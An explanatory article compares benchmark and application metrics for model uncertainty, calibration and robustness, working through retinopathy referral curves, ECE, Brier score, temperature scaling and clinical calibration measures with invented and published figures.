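# Industry-derived and academic benchmark metrics for uncertainty and robustness

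## What is being measured, and where the two kinds of metric come from

An uncertainty metric measures how well a machine-learning model's stated confidence matches its actual errors. A robustness metric measures how well the model's performance holds up on data unlike its training data. Researchers have dozens of each, mostly averages over a public test set, and use them to rank methods. People who deploy models tend to need other numbers, such as how many cases experts will have to review each day, whether the system still catches enough disease at a new hospital, and how much its mistakes will cost.

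A *benchmark metric* is a measure researchers choose to compare methods on a shared test set, with no particular use in mind. An *application metric* is one whose form or pass mark comes from how people use the system, meaning the workflow around it, the consequences of its errors or a standard it has to meet. The label "industry-derived" has no standard definition, and many application metrics come from health services and university laboratories.

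### From a photograph to a decision

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is one of the leading causes of blindness among working-age people in the developed world, and early detection can prevent the loss of sight (Leibig, Allken and colleagues, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, 2017). Screening programmes therefore photograph the retina, and a grader rates each picture as 0 (no retinopathy), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative, where fragile new vessels grow). According to Band, Rudner and colleagues in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022), international guidelines set moderate disease as the threshold for seeing an ophthalmologist, so grades 2 to 4 count as "referable".

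A model for this job takes in the photograph and outputs a probability of referable disease. The simplest way to act on that probability is to set a decision threshold and refer every patient at or above it to a specialist.

Suppose a model has scored 1,000 people, 200 of whom have referable disease. The counts below are invented.

| Predicted probability | Referable disease | No referable disease |
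|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 120 | 40 |
| 0.2 up to 0.5 | 50 | 120 |
| Below 0.2 | 30 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 |

*Prevalence*, the share of the tested population with the condition, is 20% here. With the threshold at 0.2, the clinic flags 330 people, including 170 of the 200 who have the condition, which gives a *sensitivity* of 85%. It does not flag 640 of the 800 people without the condition, which gives a *specificity* of 80%. *Accuracy* is the share of all 1,000 people that the rule classifies correctly, which is (170 + 640) / 1,000, or 81%.

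Moving the threshold to 0.5 lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 95%. Accuracy rises to 88%, even though the number of missed patients increases from 30 to 80. A rule that called everyone healthy would be 80% accurate but would miss every patient.

Prevalence also affects the share of flagged people who have the disease. At a threshold of 0.2, that share is about 52% (170 of 330). With the same sensitivity and specificity in a population where only 4% have the disease, each 1,000 people yield 34 true alarms and 192 false ones, so only 15% of those flagged have it.

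Researchers avoid relying on a single threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) for every possible threshold. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the *AUC*. The AUC equals the chance that a random diseased person scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting half. The table contains 160,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy person. The diseased person is in the higher band in 123,200 pairs, and the two share a band in 30,000, so the AUC is (123,200 + 15,000) / 160,000, or about 0.86.

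AUC needs no threshold and, other things equal, does not change with prevalence, which makes it useful for comparing methods. It also depends only on the order of the scores. If every probability in the table were halved, the AUC would stay at 0.86, but a clinic that still used a threshold of 0.2 would send fewer patients to the specialist.

### Uncertainty, calibration and robustness

*Predictive uncertainty* is a model's own estimate of how likely its prediction is to be wrong. A prediction of 0.5 can have two different causes. The data may be ambiguous (*aleatoric* uncertainty), for example because the photograph is blurred or the disease is on the border between mild and moderate. Or the model may lack knowledge (*epistemic* uncertainty), for example because the photograph comes from a camera that does not appear in the training set.

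Separating the two requires more than one prediction per image. Bayesian deep learning, the field that works on this, replaces a network's single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a network of practical size, so the field uses approximations. Monte Carlo dropout makes many predictions for the same image, switching off a random set of the network's units each time, and collects the results. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent bell curve. Deep ensembles, which are Bayesian only in a loose sense, train several networks from different random starts and average their predictions.

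With a set of sampled predictions in hand, Band and colleagues split the uncertainty using entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It peaks at 1 bit when p is 0.5. The identity is:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty. On the right, the average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information, which measures how much the sampled networks disagree, is the epistemic part. Suppose every sampled network gives 0.5 for the blurred photograph. Total uncertainty is then 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. For the unfamiliar camera, suppose half the networks give 0.05 and half give 0.95. The average is again 0.5 and the total is 1 bit, but each network alone has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the other 0.71 bits are epistemic. More training images from that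 camera could shrink the epistemic part, but they would not reduce the uncertainty caused by the blur. The split is only as reliable as the sample of networks. If they all make the same mistake, they agree with one another, and the epistemic part is close to zero even though the diagnosis is wrong.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In the table's top band, 120 of 160 people (75%) are ill, so a model whose predictions in that band average 0.75 is calibrated there, while one whose predictions average 0.95 is overconfident. Expected calibration error, the usual summary in research, averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates over the bands. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. A model that gave all 1,000 people a probability of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated on this population but wouldn't help in choosing whom to treat.

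*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use, and *robustness* is how well the model's performance holds up under that shift. Retinopathy research has a naturally occurring example in two public sets of graded photographs. One, a large set from the American source EyePACS, became known through a Kaggle competition. The other, APTOS, comes from India and involves different cameras and patients. Robustness can be measured by training a model on the American images, testing it on the Indian ones, and recording any drop in performance.

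### Ten small tables

For years, researchers in Bayesian deep learning tested their uncertainty estimates on non-medical data, such as tables from the public collection at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Hernández-Lobato and Adams, 2015) used ten datasets from that collection, each with a number to predict, such as a Boston house price or the strength of a batch of concrete. The datasets ranged from 308 to 515,345 rows, and seven had fewer than 10,000. Hernández-Lobato and Adams used networks with one hidden layer, usually of 50 units. For most datasets, they trained on a random 90% of the rows, tested on the other 10%, and repeated this 20 times.

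They reported two scores. Root mean square error (RMSE) gives the typical size of a miss and ignores uncertainty. The test log-likelihood takes uncertainty into account. If a model predicts a bell curve with centre μ and spread σ, and the true value is y, the score for that row is

−ln(σ√(2π)) − (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

and higher is better. Say the model misses a house price by 3 (the Boston prices are in thousands of dollars). With a stated spread of 3 it scores −2.5. With an overconfident spread of 1 it scores −5.4, and with a vague spread of 10, −3.3. As a measure of honest uncertainty that is quite sensible, and Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, name it as the reason the UCI experiment appealed to the field.

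They found fault with how people ran the benchmark. Some papers had trained their new method until it stopped improving, then compared it with Monte Carlo dropout results from a fixed 40 passes over the data. On the building energy efficiency dataset, dropout's RMSE was 1.66 under the short schedule. With 4,000 passes and proper tuning it was 0.54, which matched one of the methods reported to beat it. This shows that the methods were compared unequally, but gives little reason to doubt the datasets or the two scores.

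Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, examined the scores themselves. They built small artificial problems on which a slow sampling method can stand in for the exact Bayesian answer, and checked faster approximations against it. In one problem, where the training data had a gap in the middle, a fast method (the 2015 one) was far too confident inside the gap but still got the better test log-likelihood, −0.25 against −0.42. A higher score therefore need not mean a more faithful approximation. Fidelity to the exact Bayesian answer matters to theorists, but a clinic has little reason to care about it, and Yao and colleagues accept that log-likelihood may be a good guide for choosing between models.

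### Sending the hard cases to an expert

Leibig and colleagues based their 2017 study on the way a junior doctor who is unsure about a case asks a senior one. They trained a dropout network on the Kaggle photographs and ran it repeatedly on each of 53,576 test images, taking the average prediction as the diagnosis and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. They then set aside the most uncertain images, as if referring them to a specialist, and scored the network on the rest.

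When the task was to detect any retinopathy, setting aside the 20% of images the network was least certain about raised accuracy on the rest to 90% or a little more. Setting aside a random 20% left accuracy at about 87%, so the gain came from choosing the right images. For referable disease, AUC rose from 0.927 on all images to 0.947 with 20% referred and 0.956 with 30% referred. The ordinary output of a network without repeated sampling was a worse guide to referral, and on the any-disease task it was worse than random at referral rates of up to about 30%. The network's uncertainty may also track something clinical. Images from patients with one healthy and one diseased eye, whom a doctor would want to look at again, made up nearly 20% of the referred images at one setting and about 8% of the retained ones.

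No specialist read the referred images in this experiment. They were left out of the calculation, so the curves show only how the network performed on the cases it kept. Leibig and colleagues suggested this set-up as a minimal benchmark for uncertainty methods, and *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification*, a systematic review, describes later work that drew the same curves for photographs of skin lesions.

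Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, turned the idea into a public benchmark, with metrics they described as "derived from expert-domain". The accompanying code repository, *Bayesian Deep Learning Benchmarks*, asks for "expert-driven metrics of uncertainty quality". In practice these are familiar quantities, accuracy and AUC, as a function of the share of images that go to the expert. The accuracies on the Kaggle images, in per cent, were:

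| Method | Nothing referred | 30% referred | 50% referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 85.3 | 88.1 | 92.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5 | 87.1 | 91.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 86.1 | 89.9 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 84.3 | 85.0 | 88.1 |
| Single ordinary network | 84.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| Random referral | 84.2 | 84.3 | 84.8 |

In the first column, no method is clearly best, because the differences are about the size of the error bars, which run from half a point to a little over one. With half the images referred, the best method is more than six points ahead of the single ordinary network. Both comparisons use the same images and trained models, and differ only in the metric.

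Filos and colleagues also argued that methods which excel on UCI often fail in medical or automotive use, and that the field's reliance on UCI led researchers to favour the wrong methods. As evidence, they cited a 2016 ranking by Bui and colleagues that combined UCI results from several papers. Mean-field variational inference ranked well ahead of Monte Carlo dropout on UCI, with average ranks of 7.5 and 12.1 (lower is better), but Monte Carlo dropout did better on the retinal images.

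That part of the case is weaker than it looks. The paper's own table of UCI results ranks mean-field inference last of three methods by log-likelihood on seven of nine datasets, which agrees with the retinal ordering. Bui and colleagues had also used the 40-pass schedule, and Mukhoti and colleagues had shown that dropout falls well short of its best performance under that schedule. Moving from UCI to retinas changes the data, the network and the kind of task (from predicting a number to sorting into two classes) as well as the metric, so any of these could cause a reversal. The paper reports no log-likelihoods on the retinal images, so we don't know whether a good benchmark metric would have put the methods in the same order there.

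The sounder objection to UCI is that most of its tables have only a few hundred or a few thousand rows, so a method that works on them may be unusable on large images. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method, did well in the 2016 ranking but could not have run on the retinal data. A thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), warns that dropping UCI altogether may also be a mistake, because recent work leans heavily towards image classification, and the error in a predicted number can be any size, unlike the error in a predicted class. Some recent papers still use the UCI tables. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) ranks methods by log-likelihood over 20 random 90/10 splits, and *Denoising Implicit Variational Inference* (2026) uses a single hidden layer of 50 units.

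### Workflow, error costs and required standards

The referral curve is based on a workflow in which the model can pass cases to an expert whose time is limited, and it would have little practical use without such an expert. A clinic whose specialists can read 20% of its patients' images can look up the performance at that point on the curve. A clinic that needs 95% accuracy on the automatic decisions can use the curve to find how much specialist time to pay for. Band and colleagues describe both uses for the RETINA Benchmark, the larger successor to the 2019 benchmark.

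*Error costs* produce a different kind of metric. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that in grading retinopathy, a missed case can mean irreversible loss of sight, whereas a false alarm leads to a follow-up examination. In the invented table, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds 50 more patients and adds 120 false alarms, or 2.4 false alarms per additional patient found. Anyone who thinks a missed case is worse than 2.4 unnecessary examinations should prefer the lower threshold, even though accuracy falls by seven percentage points. Accuracy also implies a ratio between the two errors, but it weights them equally, which hardly anybody in eye care would accept. Net benefit, a measure from clinical statistics, makes the ratio explicit.

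*Required standards* supply a pass mark. Leibig and colleagues cite two British standards for sight-threatening retinopathy: the minimum then in force in the National Health Service (NHS) screening programme, 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and an older British Diabetic Association recommendation of 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a population like the one in the table, a system exactly at the NHS minimum misses 30 people and raises 160 false alarms, while one exactly at the older standard misses 40 and raises 40. The model in the table meets the NHS minimum at a threshold of 0.2 but falls short of the older standard at both thresholds. A purchaser could not learn either fact from the model's AUC of 0.86. However, a pass mark cannot be used to determine which of two passing systems is better.

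Real evaluations mix these sources. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) counts the missed cases that remain after referral, a metric that reflects both a workflow and a judgment about which error matters. On images from the dataset it was trained on, one model referred 73 of 366 cases and missed no disease in the rest. On another dataset, it referred about the same share of cases and missed 519 among the rest.

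The two kinds of metric do not correspond to a division between companies and universities. Everyone on the 2019 benchmark paper gave Oxford as their affiliation, but the metric came from clinical practice. The 2017 study came from an ophthalmic research institute in Tübingen and also listed an affiliation with the lens maker Carl Zeiss Vision. Band and colleagues worked at Oxford and Google, took advice on task design from the chief executive of EyePACS, and used the NHS's pass marks on their plots.

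A single paper can combine a practical motivation with an academic metric. *Not Just How Much, But Where* justifies its experiment on the grounds that some clinical errors have worse consequences than others, then summarizes each method by the area under a curve that covers a range of referral rates. A screening service operates at one referral rate, and the method with the best area may not be the best at that rate.

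## Calibration in research and in clinical validation

Machine-learning papers usually report calibration as one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Clinical statisticians prefer a curve, with a few numbers that show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low. The direction matters to a clinic because it acts on the probability itself. If a clinic refers everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, a patient whose true risk is 25% does not get referred when the model outputs 15%.

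### Three scores for one set of predictions

Take the 1,000 people in the retinopathy example again, and suppose the model gave everyone in a band the same probability.

| Band | People | Predicted probability | Expected cases | Actual cases | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or above | 160 | 0.90 | 144 | 120 | 75% |
| 0.2 up to 0.5 | 170 | 0.40 | 68 | 50 | 29% |
| Below 0.2 | 670 | 0.02 | 13.4 | 30 | 4.5% |
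| Total | 1,000 | | 225.4 | 200 | 20% |

"Expected cases" is the number of people multiplied by the predicted probability. This model's predictions are too extreme at both ends. Only 75% of the people given a 90% probability of being ill are ill, while more than 4% of those given a 2% probability are.

ECE takes the gap between prediction and observed rate in each band (researchers call the bands "bins"), ignores its sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

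ECE = Σ (people in bin / all people) × |average prediction in bin − observed rate in bin|

The same sum is easier with counts. The differences between expected and actual cases are 24, 18 and 16.6, which add up to 58.6. Dividing by 1,000 people gives an ECE of 0.059, so the predictions are off by about six percentage points on average. A related measure, the maximum calibration error, is the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.15 in the top bin.

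The *Brier score* needs no bins. Write y = 1 for a person with the disease, y = 0 for a person without it, and p for the predicted probability. Then

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A perfect model scores 0. An ill person with a prediction of 0.90 adds 0.01 to the total, and a healthy person with the same prediction adds 0.81. The average over all 1,000 people is 0.100.

The *log-likelihood* for a yes-or-no outcome is

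Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and higher (closer to zero) is better. Machine-learning papers often flip the sign and call it negative log-likelihood, cross-entropy or log loss. The model in the table scores −342. This score is much harsher than the Brier score on confident mistakes. The 30 ill people whom the model put at 2% contribute 117 of those 342 points, although they are only 3% of the population.

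Both of these scores mix calibration with *discrimination*, the ability to separate ill people from healthy ones, which AUC measures. If the clinic replaced each band's prediction with the observed rate, ECE would fall to zero, but the Brier score would fall only from 0.100 to 0.094. The remaining 0.094 is there because the model cannot distinguish ill people from healthy ones within each band.

### Temperature scaling

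Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced ECE in a 2015 paper. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used it as the main measure. The paper compared LeNet, a small 5-layer image classifier from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a research set of small pictures in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

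Guo and colleagues attribute this to training, which pushes up the log-likelihood on the training images. Once a network classifies nearly all of those images correctly, it can still raise the log-likelihood by moving its probabilities closer to 1. In one of their training runs, the log-likelihood on test images got worse while the error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. They also found worse calibration in deeper and wider networks and in those with less regularization (penalties that restrain the weights), but they did not claim that these choices were the cause.

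Guo and colleagues recommended *temperature scaling* as the repair. It divides every logit, the raw score a network produces before it computes probabilities, by one positive number T. For a yes-or-no question, the logit is the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). With T = 2, the odds for a probability of 0.90 change from 9:1 to their square root, 3:1, so the probability becomes 0.75. Likewise, 0.10 becomes 0.25, and 0.50 stays the same. The user picks the T that gives the best log-likelihood on a separate set of labelled cases and leaves the network itself unchanged. The method was surprisingly effective on most of the datasets they tried.

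*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains why temperature scaling works so well and where it can go wrong. Finding the temperature T is an easy problem with a single best answer, provided the network got at least one case in the labelled set wrong. If it got none wrong, which can easily happen when the set is small, the best T is zero and the network becomes completely certain of every prediction. One safeguard the paper gives is to forbid values of T below 1. Temperature scaling is now part of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.

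Temperature scaling is appealing largely because it never changes which class is most likely, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. In yes-or-no screening, though, the property only guarantees that decisions stay the same at a threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 20%, setting T = 2 can raise a patient's predicted risk from 10% to 25%, which changes the decision from no action to a referral.

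Pulling every probability towards 50% also has an awkward effect when a disease is uncommon. The best temperature for the 1,000 people in the table is about 1.35. Clinical statisticians would more often use logistic recalibration, which is close to what machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling. It fits a shift as well as a multiplier:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

| | Original | Temperature scaling | Logistic recalibration |
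|---|---|---|---|
| Top band (observed 0.75) | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Middle band (observed 0.29) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Bottom band (observed 0.045) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Expected cases (actual 200) | 225 | 242 | 200 |
| ECE | 0.059 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Log-likelihood | −342 | −326 | −316 |

Temperature scaling improves both research scores here, and yet the total number of expected cases moves further from the truth. A service that planned its specialist appointments from that total would be better off with the original model. The shift a fixes this, because it can lower everyone's risk at once. (These fits use the same 1,000 people for fitting and scoring, which flatters both methods. A real study would keep the two groups apart.)

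The multiplier used in temperature scaling is much older than deep learning. Mattei and Loureiro trace the method back to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 tested whether yes-or-no predictions were calibrated by checking whether the multiplier equalled 1. Medical researchers still use versions of his test and call the multiplier the calibration slope.

### Bins, labels and a useless model with a perfect score

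The person who calculates ECE chooses the bins, and this choice can change the result considerably. For example, merging the two lower bands in the table reduces ECE from 0.059 to 0.025 without changing any prediction. The middle band has 18 more expected cases than observed cases and the bottom band has 16.6 fewer, so the errors almost cancel when the bands are combined. Merging bins can never raise ECE on a given dataset.

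Very fine bins create a different problem. If a bin holds ten people, each with a true and predicted risk of 20%, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 0.10. With 1,000 people in the bin, the chance gap is about 0.01. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people each and scored the exact probabilities that had generated the data. Although these probabilities were correct, their average ECE was 0.033. A method with an ECE of 0.03 on a test set of that size may therefore be perfectly calibrated.

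ECE also depends on which probability is used. Guo and colleagues use top-label confidence, the probability of the predicted class, and compare it with how often that class was correct. A clinic needs the probability of disease. For example, a model might give 100 people a 90% risk, of whom 80 are ill, and another 100 people a 10% risk, of whom none are ill. Its top-label confidence is 90% for all 200 people, and its prediction is correct for 180 of them, so the ECE is zero. As disease probabilities, both sets of predictions are ten percentage points too high, so the ECE is 0.10. The predicted risks add up to 100 cases, but only 80 people are ill. Two papers can therefore report different quantities as the ECE of a screening model.

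ECE's most basic weakness, which appears even without specially arranged cases, is that it can rank a constant prediction above a more useful model. Predicting 0.20 for all 1,000 people is calibrated but doesn't help in choosing whom to treat. Its ECE is zero, better than the 0.059 of the model in the table. Its AUC is 0.5, no better than tossing a coin, because every pair of people is tied. The model does much better on both the Brier score (0.100, against 0.160 for the constant prediction) and the log-likelihood (−342 against −500).

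Some methods are tuned to achieve a low ECE. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes a variant of temperature scaling that fits one temperature per class by minimizing ECE on held-out data instead of the usual loss. A low ECE is weaker evidence of good probabilities for such a method than for one fitted on log-likelihood.

### Height, spread and the calibration curve

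Clinical statisticians split the question of calibration into levels, each stricter than the one before. Van Calster and colleagues describe four of them.

*Mean calibration* compares the average predicted risk with the share of people who have the disease. The usual measure is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, the actual number of cases divided by the expected number. For the retinopathy model it is 200 / 225.4, or 0.89. A ratio below 1 means the predicted risks are too high overall, and a ratio above 1 means they are too low. The *calibration intercept* measures the same error as the amount that must be added to everyone's predicted log odds to make the totals agree. Here it is −0.38, and the ideal is 0.

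*Weak calibration* also requires the predictions to have the right spread. The *calibration slope*, the multiplier b in the recalibration formula above, measures this and is ideally 1. A slope below 1, such as the retinopathy model's 0.68, means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the prevalence. Average and spread are independent, so a model can have one right and the other wrong.

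*Moderate calibration* requires that 10% of people with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease, and likewise for every other predicted risk. Researchers check this by plotting the observed rate against the predicted risk. A calibrated model follows the diagonal. Because few people share exactly the same prediction, estimating the observed rate requires pooling people with similar predictions. The older method groups them into tenths. A *smoothed calibration curve* instead uses a flexible regression to estimate the disease rate at each predicted risk, mainly from people whose predictions are close to it. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between this curve and the diagonal over all the people in the dataset. It is a smoothed analogue of ECE, and it depends on the choice of smoother much as ECE depends on the bins.

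*Strong calibration* requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of the characteristics that the model uses. Suppose a model gives 200 people a 20% risk and 40 of them are ill, which satisfies moderate calibration. If 35 of those cases are among the 100 people who have had diabetes for decades, a model that uses diabetes duration should have given the two halves different risks. Van Calster and colleagues regard strong calibration as unachievable in practice and suggest drawing separate curves for important subgroups as a partial substitute. Strong calibration would be hard even to check for a model that reads photographs, because no two photographs are alike. The constant prediction of 20% passes the first and third levels but fails this one.

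Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, use two real datasets to show why they want these measures reported together. One model estimates the chance of dying within 30 days of a heart attack. They tested it on 38,642 people, 7.0% of whom died. The O:E ratio was close to ideal at 1.01, but the slope was 0.72. The smoothed curve shows that predictions up to about 15% were good and those above 20% were too high. The other model estimates the chance that breast cancer returns within five years, and they tested it on 686 patients. The slope was close to ideal at 1.10, but the O:E ratio was 1.27, so the model had badly underestimated the number of recurrences.

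The heart attack example also shows how an average can hide large errors. Its ICI was only 0.017 because most patients had low predicted risks, and the model predicted those risks accurately. Splitting the patients into tenths would have hidden the problem too. Nine of the ten groups lie below a predicted risk of 20%, and the last has an average prediction of about 40%, so the grouped plot stops before the region where the errors are worst. Riley and colleagues warn that grouping "can be gamed", since a researcher can pick the number of groups that looks best.

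They leave open that the heart attack model could be useful to doctors who would act at a risk somewhere between 5% and 10%, because its calibration in that range was very good. Whether a very sick patient's risk is 50% or 70% probably makes no difference to treatment. The curve needs to be right near the threshold, and ECE and ICI can't show whether it is, because they average over everyone.

### Equal errors, opposite decisions

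Suppose 1,000 people each have a true risk of 10%, and a doctor treats anyone whose predicted risk is 10% or more. One model predicts a risk of 5% for everyone, and another predicts 15%.

| | Model predicting 5% | Model predicting 15% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |
| Log-likelihood per person | −0.346 | −0.336 |
| O:E ratio | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| Calibration intercept | +0.75 | −0.46 |
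| People treated | 0 | 1,000 |

The two models have the same ECE and Brier score, and their log-likelihoods differ only slightly, but their O:E ratios and intercepts differ clearly. With the 5% model, 100 people with the disease go untreated, and with the 15% model, 900 people without it are treated unnecessarily.

At a threshold of exactly 10%, neither model is worse than the other. Treating at 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and treating all 1,000 people yields exactly that ratio, so treating everyone is no better or worse than treating nobody. If the doctor's threshold is 8%, everyone should be treated, and the 5% model does harm because it leads the doctor to treat nobody. If the threshold is 12%, nobody should be treated, and the 15% model does harm because it leads the doctor to treat everyone. Both models have an ECE of 0.05 in every case,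 because ECE does not reflect the direction of the error or the threshold at which people will act. A reader needs to know both to judge which model is harmful.

### Which measures a wrong model can win

Van Calster and colleagues wrote *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) for a group within STRATOS, an international initiative on statistical methods. The guidance covers 32 measures for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome in medicine and checks each against two requirements.

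The first requirement is that the measure be *proper*, meaning that no set of probabilities has a better expected score than the true ones. Mean absolute prediction error, the average distance between prediction and outcome, is not proper. If everyone's true risk is 20%, predicting 0.20 for all of them gives an average distance of 0.32 (0.8 for the fifth who are ill, 0.2 for the rest), while predicting that everyone is certainly healthy gives a better score of 0.20. The Brier score averages the squared distance, so predicting the true risk scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.20 for predicting zero. A measure is *strictly* proper if only the true probabilities reach the best expected score, and *semi-proper* if other sets can tie with them. AUC is semi-proper, since halving every probability leaves it unchanged.

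The guidance also requires a measure to have a clear purpose. It should either describe statistical performance without considering the consequences of errors, or account for those consequences properly. Seventeen of the 32 measures meet both requirements and fourteen meet one. The F1 score, a popular machine-learning measure that averages sensitivity with the share of flagged people who are ill, meets neither.

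Accuracy is improper at most of the thresholds a doctor would use, meaning that a distorted model can score higher than the true probabilities. In the simulation with known true probabilities, prevalence was about 30% and the decision threshold was 10%. The true probabilities gave an accuracy of 41%. A distorted version, which cut every probability below 0.5 to a tenth of its value and moved the rest close to 1, gave 74% because it flagged far fewer people. Accuracy treats false alarms and missed cases as equally serious, whereas choosing a 10% threshold implies that a missed case is nine times as serious as a false alarm.

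The guidance's table of measures seems wrong to list ECE as strictly proper. Predicting the prevalence for everyone also achieves a perfect expected score, apart from chance error, even though the prevalence is not each person's true risk. By the guidance's own definition, ECE can therefore be semi-proper at best. The simulation did not show this because none of its eleven models predicted the prevalence for everyone.

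The guidance recommends four things for every study: AUC, a calibration plot (preferably smoothed), a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the condition. The plot is the only calibration assessment it recommends. It rates ECE "not inadvisable, but not essential either", because ECE and its smoothed variants do not show the type or direction of miscalibration. The O:E ratio, intercept, slope, Brier score and log-likelihood all receive the same rating.

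Medical researchers have often ignored calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, called it the "Achilles heel" of predictive analytics and complained that it received little attention. *Clinical Prediction Models for Prognosis of Colorectal Liver Metastases* reviewed 71 studies of models for patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Seventy reported AUC, but 30 reported nothing about calibration, and only four gave a calibration slope and three an intercept. According to *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, AI papers frequently rely on accuracy, sensitivity, F1 and similar measures, which do not measure calibration. The guidance therefore describes a standard that clinical statisticians advocate but that medical papers usually fall well short of. Many of them report less about calibration than a machine-learning paper that gives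 ECE.

### The ovarian tumour model

The guidance applies all 32 measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it with data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The validation data came from 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour. Doctors can use the estimate to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery, and the more extensive kind is commonly recommended when the estimated risk is 10% or higher.

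ADNEX separated benign from malignant tumours well, with an AUC of 0.91, but the risks it predicted were too low. The observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio was 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29), or 434 observed malignancies against about 353 expected. The calibration intercept of 0.81 also indicated underestimation. The calibration slope was 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of the predicted risks was about right. Nearly the whole calibration curve lay above the diagonal.

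ADNEX's ECE was 0.091. The average predicted risk was about 39.5% and the actual rate was 48.5%, so almost all of the ECE came from underestimating risk. The ECE alone doesn't show this, because it would be the same for a model that overestimated everyone's risk by nine points, or for one whose errors went in both directions, and each of these would need a different correction. The ICI, a smoothed alternative, was 0.094 and doesn't show the direction of the errors either.

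Van Calster and colleagues then applied logistic recalibration.

| Measure | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Log-likelihood | −370 | −337 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 79% | 69% |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 95.4% | 98.4% |
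| Specificity at a 10% threshold | 64.3% | 41.5% |

The O:E ratio and slope in the right-hand column are perfect because the recalibration used these same 894 women, and a fit of this kind always produces those values on its own data. The corrected model's performance at another hospital is unknown.

Accuracy fell because recalibration raised every woman's predicted risk, which pushed more of them over the 10% threshold. Based on the reported percentages, the recalibrated model catches 13 more malignant tumours (427 against 414) and raises 105 more false alarms (269 against 164). Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so a team that selected models by accuracy would have rejected the recalibrated one. But a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine false alarms for each extra malignancy found, and the recalibrated model adds about eight, so it is very slightly better by the doctors'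 own standard.

The recalibrated ECE is estimated at 0.017, but its 95% interval, 0.019 to 0.050, doesn't include that estimate. Van Calster and colleagues calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the original group of women and recalculating the ECE each time. The bias described earlier probably explains the mismatch. Each new sample adds chance gaps between prediction and outcome, and because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, they almost always raise it.

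### Comparing many models

Researchers who use ECE can fairly reply that ranking methods requires single numbers. A hospital considering one model can study its calibration curve, but a benchmark with 20 methods, ten datasets and five training runs each would produce 1,000 curves, more than anyone would read. The guidance doesn't dispute this. It focuses on judging a model for use in care and acknowledges that it did not directly discuss comparisons between models, for which it says proper overall measures become more interesting.

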